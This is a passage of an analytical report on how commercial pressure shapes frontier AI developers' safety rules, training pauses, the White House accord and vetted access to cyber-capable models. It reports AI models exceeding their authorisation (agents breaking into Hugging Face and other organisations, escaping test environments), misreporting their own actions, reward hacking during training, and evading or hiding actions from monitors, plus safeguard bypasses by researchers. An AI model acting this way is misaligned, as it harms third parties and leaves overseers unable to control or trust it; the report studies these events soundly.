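OpenAI has relaxed the usage policy rule most relevant to such accidents. Its March 2023 policies barred customers from using its models to manage or operate critical infrastructure in energy, transport or water. OpenAI removed this outright ban in January 2024, in a rewrite that it said would make the policies clearer. The October 2025 version bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review.

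The 2023 rule would have barred a water company from using GPT to help run its pumps, but the later rule allowed this as long as a person reviewed the important decisions.

OpenAI's rewrite is the written change that bears most directly on industrial customers, but the evidence that competition caused it is weak. OpenAI said it made the change for clarity. The rewrite came 20 months before OpenAI first contacted Hitachi, and it also removed a general ban on military uses, so infrastructure may not have been the main concern. OpenAI may have wanted to sell to industrial customers long before it had any, or it may have decided that the old rule also prohibited harmless uses.

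Meta kept a ban on operating critical infrastructure and heavy machinery in the terms for its Llama models. That fits the idea that a developer with less to gain from industrial sales has less reason to relax its rules. But Meta lost very little by keeping the ban, because Llama was free to download and Meta could hardly see what users did with it. Anthropic, which does sell to industry, tightened its conditions for dangerous autonomous equipment in November 2026, so pressure to win industrial customers doesn't always lead to looser rules.

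### Proposals to slow down together

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies wanted a solution to the problem of acting alone. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

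In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers needed to slow down immediately, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed three steps, which differ in who has to agree to them.

- Embedded evaluators: each developer gives a team from outside the company continuing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
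- Coordination among developers in democratic countries on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires other companies to take part and, for some measures, government support, because companies that agree to limit what they do can run into legal difficulties.
- Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify that they comply.

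Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Concern for that advantage explains the division fairly well. An on-site evaluator takes away some of a developer's privacy and convenience but needn't delay a model, while a limit on the rate of progress could make the developer lose its lead. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

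Embedded evaluators could still make the later steps easier. If OpenAI can't tell whether Anthropic is really slowing down, it has good reason to keep going. Evaluators who see how a model is trained could tell each company whether the other is keeping its word. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, although an AI developer, unlike a bank, can cancel the arrangement because it is voluntary.

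Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Altman's pledge is a case of one developer's promise leading a rival to make a stricter one. But the Hugging Face breach had already put OpenAI under pressure to do something similar, so Anthropic's promise was not the only cause.

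Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus in October and concluded that, beyond the evaluators, the company would do nothing about pacing by itself. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would unilaterally delay training its next model. It had not promised in writing to do this, and it has not promised to do it again.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

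Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a careful company leads others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He adds only that something similar sometimes happens with customers. If customers were already a strong force for caution, he would probably have emphasized them more.

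Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considers Anthropic's best practices still woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the acceleration. He also points out that a company can set an example without leading, which Amodei concedes. This point is hard to answer, since Amodei's reason for staying in front is only that the example works better from there.

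### The White House accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is two pages long and voluntary, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

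Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and a board committee will oversee all of this. The companies will also meet to set common standards.

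The signatories didn't make these commitments conditional on each other. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as calling the controls critical whether or not the law requires them. On paper, this makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use, because a signatory can't easily excuse weak controls by pointing to another signatory that has promised the same controls. But the accord doesn't bind developers outside the group, such as Alibaba.

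The accord is also less demanding than Amodei's proposal, although he describes it as advocating similar steps. It doesn't require evaluators to have continuing access, so a periodic audit might be enough. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A developer that fails because its ambitious controls don't always work could therefore pass by replacing them with modest ones that do.

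The accord also does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The table lists what each developer has promised to do on its own and what it has made conditional on other developers' actions. The entries for Google and Meta in the last column come from their 2025 frameworks.

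| Developer | Promised regardless of rivals | Dependent on what others do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; regular risk reports; ASL-3 protections; the accord's controls | Delaying a highly capable model; following its recommendations for the industry; joint limits on pace |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; stricter isolation and monitoring; the accord's controls | Keeping its safeguards at their current level, under the 2025 clause |
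| Google | The accord's controls | Adopting the safeguards in its framework |
| Meta | The accord's controls | Whether a model counts as "uniquely" enabling an attack |
| xAI | The accord's controls | No stated condition in the accord |

Most of the promises in the middle column concern checking and reporting, which a developer can do without slowing development. The promises that could make it fall behind its rivals are mostly in the last column.

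## Has commercial pressure changed when models are released?

What a developer releases, and when, is better evidence of how it handles commercial pressure than its promises, which it can reword without slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, but both also kept launching new models.

### Hurry in testing and in training

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in a new model, when they once had months. The newspaper linked this to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which may be true, but such tests find only the kinds of danger they were designed to find.

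OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the equivalent document. It said the release was experimental, but that label didn't change which model people were using.

OpenAI was more cautious with an open model planned for July 2025. A week before the launch date, Altman postponed it for extra safety tests without setting a new date, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). It was the second delay that summer, and the model came out in August.

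OpenAI has published its recent system cards more promptly. It released the card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the day GPT-6 began reaching all ChatGPT users, and in November it linked to a card from its launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Readers can learn from a launch-day card what the company tested, but not whether the testers had enough time.

The clearest sign of hurry in 2026 comes from Anthropic's account of its own training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and earns a reward when a grading program scores its work as successful. If the grading is flawed, the model can learn to cheat. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It later found problems in more than 10% of the tasks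 in use, and staff had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

To find out what effects such flaws can have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as badly.

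Hurried training can plausibly make a model dangerous long before anyone sets a release date. Anthropic doesn't explain why it was producing training tasks so quickly. Competition is an obvious possible reason, but a company with no rivals might also have produced tasks faster than it could check them.

### Break-ins by developers' own agents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

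OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. An outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by its Muse model, also during a test by an outside firm.

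The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

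Developers often turn off a model's usual safeguards during cyber tests to measure its full abilities. These break-ins are therefore little evidence of how a model would behave for a paying customer with its safeguards on. But they happened during testing, so a later launch date would not have prevented them, which helps explain why the pauses that followed mostly affected training and testing.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

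Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because a US government order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

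Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only a few vetted organisations could use it.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Outsiders therefore rely largely on Anthropic's account of why the government acted.

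Anthropic was using the marginal-risk argument. If GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable does little to protect anyone and sends customers to OpenAI. The argument seems fairly strong for this bypass, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a worse one.

There isn't much evidence that Anthropic rushed the launch. It says that it and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before release. It also warned at launch that people would probably find some ways round the safeguards.

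Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had lifted the controls after working with Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost. Customers could still use its older Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. A more lasting drawback is Anthropic's new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests.

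### OpenAI's hold on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. After more tests, including one in which Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the "critical" threshold, and launched it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

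Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the delay gives the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

OpenAI slowed its training over the same summer. For two weeks it stopped RL training of the latest models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding, and says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

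A rough calculation suggests that lost time cost OpenAI more than idle computers did. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million, and OpenAI could have given them other work. By October, the company was reportedly taking in nearly $1 billion a week.

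Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means giving a company as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios also quoted a prediction that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

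OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and programmers within days. It intended to keep the limits on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for longer. Semafor saw OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race.

The evidence conflicts on whether Astra was ready for release. OpenAI built a trap modelled on the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and ran it without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

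Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a problem because OpenAI relies partly on that monitoring to catch the model taking unauthorised actions. A company in less of a hurry might have tried to fix this before releasing the model, though OpenAI could reply that it had added several other protections.

### A second pause, and the model OpenAI shelved

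On 20 September, an OpenAI research model bypassed its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity. Perhaps the alert didn't count as serious enough at first. If it did, staff didn't follow the rule in the first publicly known case where it applied.

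OpenAI then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

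Three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

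During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done, more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

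According to Jain, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, which is valuable to a customer who wants a job finished but also makes the model more likely to continue when it should stop and ask permission. In a factory, such a model might order a substitute for a missing part without telling anyone, instead of reporting that the part is missing.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially bad time. The news came out on 28 September, the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 and the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But other pressures favoured caution. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

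OpenAI also had other products ready to sell, which makes restraint much easier for a company. At the conference it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard prices. A week earlier, two days into the training pause, it had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Customers had three new models to try during the 11-day pause, and the original Astra was still available.

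### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had twice interrupted its training before the summer's break-ins became public. In February it noticed signs of cheating while training a model called Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier version.

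In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it paused most new product features, which directly limited what it could offer customers. Most teams had met their security targets by early summer.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks. It told Axios it needed the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review.

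Anthropic later admitted that these checks gave no warning before release that the models could misbehave this badly. A company can follow its testing schedule exactly and still release a model with a serious fault.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November affects only a future product and that current models remain on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a pause in releases, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), like Rojas, reports a delay to training.

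Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei calls the delays costly. Most of the commercial cost would come in 2027, if a competitor were selling a better model while Anthropic was still finishing its own.

### Public harm or advance thresholds?

These events could mean that developers stop only after public harm or government action, or that the thresholds they had set in advance worked as intended. The table lists ten decisions to stop, delay or withdraw something. All dates are in 2026 except those for the open model.

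| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones its open model, July 2025 | Wish for more safety tests | A few weeks | Released in August 2025 |
| Anthropic discards some training of Mythos Preview, February | Signs of cheating | Three days of training lost | Training resumed |
| Anthropic freezes changes to practice tasks, April | Its checks couldn't keep up | About a month | Ended |
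| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, June | Government order | 19 days | Back on sale since 1 July |
| OpenAI pauses RL training, summer | Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and risky RL tasks, summer | Break-ins by Claude | Several weeks for the RL tasks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
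| OpenAI holds back Astra, August | Possible "Critical" cyber rating | Unknown | On sale since September, with cyber limits |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failed internal tests | Release cancelled | Base model kept for further training |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Higher safety standard; no incident, it says | At least six weeks | Still delayed |

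Public harm or government action was the immediate trigger for three of the ten: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the two companies' summer pauses. A published threshold was the main trigger for the hold on Astra and contributed to OpenAI's summer pause. In the other six, which had neither trigger, a developer found a problem itself or decided that it wanted a higher standard.

The result changes if the Hugging Face breach influenced every later decision, because seven of the ten decisions would then have followed public harm or government action. This is plausible, since a source told Axios that the breach had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about safety. The other three decisions are the open model's delay and the two Anthropic made in February and April, for which the main evidence is Anthropic's own August post. Developers may also have made cautious or hasty decisions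 that they never disclosed.

Developers have sometimes stopped before any public harm, but they stopped far more often after it had occurred. The thresholds have had less effect. OpenAI's did lead the company to monitor all use of Astra with tools as soon as it suspected the model was Critical. But the Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, and not Astra.

Fable 5 is also the only product in the table that a developer took off the market, and the government forced the developer to do so. All the other decisions affected training, testing or models that weren't yet on sale. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, because withdrawing a product immediately loses paying customers. But a company that cared only about safety might act much the same way, since its newest models are usually the most capable and the least tested.

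## Who gets the most dangerous cyber models, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI let only vetted customers make full use of models that are good at finding security flaws in software. A power company needs the same skill from a model to find and fix flaws in its own software as a criminal needs to find those flaws and break in, so a developer can't easily remove the dangerous part and sell the rest.

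Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it. An infrastructure operator would want to know about such a flaw before anyone else, and would presumably pay for a model that could find it.

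### What the models did in simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

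A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With samples this small, a gap as large as three versus six would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to a power station or factory. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office IT part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack operational technology. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

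Both ranges were easier than real targets. The model started with access to the network, and there were no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an attack that triggers an alert at step five may end there because someone disconnects the computer. Success on an undefended range therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, or work fast enough that detection wouldn't matter. It also doesn't show whether a plant's physical protection, such as a relief valve, would limit the damage.

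AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", on 1 December. The range has stronger security and automated protection on its computers, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

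AISI gave the models only a goal and let them work out the method. That resembles part of OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" cyber threshold, which covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. But the range again had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range was also an office network, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on plant equipment. An earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

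Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. When OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts designed to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer relaxes the safeguards for vetted customers, those customers get a model closer to the ones AISI tested.

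### Project Glasswing and what followed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search for vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

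Google was also a partner. It used Mythos Preview to secure its own software and offered the model to other participants through its cloud service, so it could make money from a rival's restricted model.

Most of the named partners were technology companies. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, from industries including power and water. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many are utilities and how many write software for utilities.

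In August Anthropic made the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 available through security companies' products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for its other models. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and even the lowest, Defense Access, includes Mythos 5.1. Individuals can apply for that tier with a photo ID and sometimes a selfie.

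According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program's top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that carry out authorised attacks on systems such as power grids to test them. Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for this tier, and most operators need only Defense Access. Every tier prohibits causing physical damage.

Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

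The success rate with Red Team access was 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% that Opus 5.5 achieved with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Some blocks remain at this tier, including on deploying ransomware, but the safeguards barely limit a Red Team customer on the tasks in the test. Safety then depends on whether Anthropic chose the customer well and notices misuse in time. To help detect misuse, Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data. Organisations vouch for many of their own security controls, such as background checks on staff.

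### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individual security workers who passed automated identity checks got fewer refusals, and a few organisations got more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

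OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. This version of GPT-5.4 refuses fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI offered a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. It said it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between access levels with a published vulnerability. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the vulnerability, but it writes the code for a user with Trusted Access. If that user then asks it to attack a live system, GPT-5.5 refuses, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. A security team might need such a test to find out whether its own server is exposed, but the request alone doesn't show whose server it is.

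OpenAI now organises access through Daybreak, its suite of cyber-security products, which has two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI says a purchase alone does not guarantee access to either. The table compares these tiers with Anthropic's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; basic security controls for organisations | Investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software, confirm vulnerabilities |
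| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing; stricter security controls | Simulate attacks on systems whose owners have agreed |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Test power grids and other critical systems by attacking them |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity, intended use and risk | Do defensive work with fewer refusals from some models |
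| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Identity, intended use and risk; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Carry out authorised attacks; use specialised cyber models |

OpenAI mostly gives Blue customers freer use of models it has already improved on. They get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red.

### What Hitachi could do with this access

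Hitachi's cyber-security team is a likely customer for both programmes. In June, Hitachi planned to get access to OpenAI's security models through Trusted Access, with the team first using them on systems that Hitachi supplies. The team also works with Anthropic to detect and respond to threats to infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Hitachi partners with Anthropic to deploy Claude across 290,000 employees*.

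If Hitachi got access, the railways that buy from it would not get access too. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and bars customers from passing it on, although it has a separate programme for partners that serve others. Anthropic requires a company to get separate approval for each security service it sells. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the supplier's staff would run Claude and review its output, and the railway would receive only the finished work.

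Under this arrangement, fewer organisations have access to a powerful model, and a railway can benefit from the model without learning to use it. If Hitachi finds a flaw in its signalling software, it can write an update to fix it, but the railway still has to install the update.

### Why discovery outruns repair

A power station may have to stop a generator to install a software patch, so its operators usually wait for a planned shutdown. They need to test the patch beforehand, because an update that slows a controller by a fraction of a second could disrupt the process it controls. Some plants use decades-old computers that no longer receive patches.

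This delay is a problem because security researchers eventually publish the flaws they find. Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

Suppose a plant installs patches only at an annual shutdown, and patches come out at random times of year. The average patch then waits six months, and only about 12% (45/365) are installed within 45 days. For the other 88%, attackers could read about the flaw while the plant was still exposed to it.

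Even in ordinary software, repairs have fallen behind. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number patched is low partly because many maintainers were still within their 90-day window. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of one Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

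By October, Anthropic and its partners had found over 135,000 vulnerabilities, and more than 9,300 patches had been released, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The resulting ratio of about 7% is a poor measure of the repair rate because the figures come mostly from 33 reports and the organisations sorted their findings differently. No one has published a separate figure for industrial equipment, where the rate is probably lower.

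Restricted access gives operators some time, because attackers have to find the same flaws without the best models. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. A plant with one shutdown a year would get at most one chance to install patches in that time.

The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A plant can rarely fix vulnerabilities that quickly, but it can often disconnect an old controller from the network and keep the machine running. However, products such as Hitachi's HMAX and IFS's Resolve need data from equipment, so a plant that isolates its machines for safety may lose some of the benefit of industrial AI.

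Companies can also sell services that fix software vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly reported that SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in a Japanese joint venture, announced an AI patching service in June 2026 aimed at 3,000 large companies that operate infrastructure.

### Caution or a sales channel?

Restricted release can be seen as a precaution that also happens to help sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most of its paying customers, let competitors use it, and later capped the number of users in its upper tiers. A company that only wanted sales would have little reason to turn away users after the 75th.

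A more sceptical view is that these programmes are a sales channel. Free credits introduce large companies to a model they will later pay for, and a product that Anthropic considers too dangerous for the public sounds impressive. Rivals then have to offer something similar to more people. Demand is strong, and Anthropic warns that the number of applications for Red Team Access has pushed reviews past its two-week target.

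OpenAI's April expansion fits the sceptical view because it came a week after Glasswing. OpenAI also wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. But OpenAI's programme was already two months old, and training and testing GPT-5.4-Cyber probably took longer than a week. Anthropic may have influenced the announcement's date and wording more than the decision to widen access. Anthropic had already promised a verification programme for security workers on 7 April, so its later widening of access wasn't simply a reply to OpenAI.

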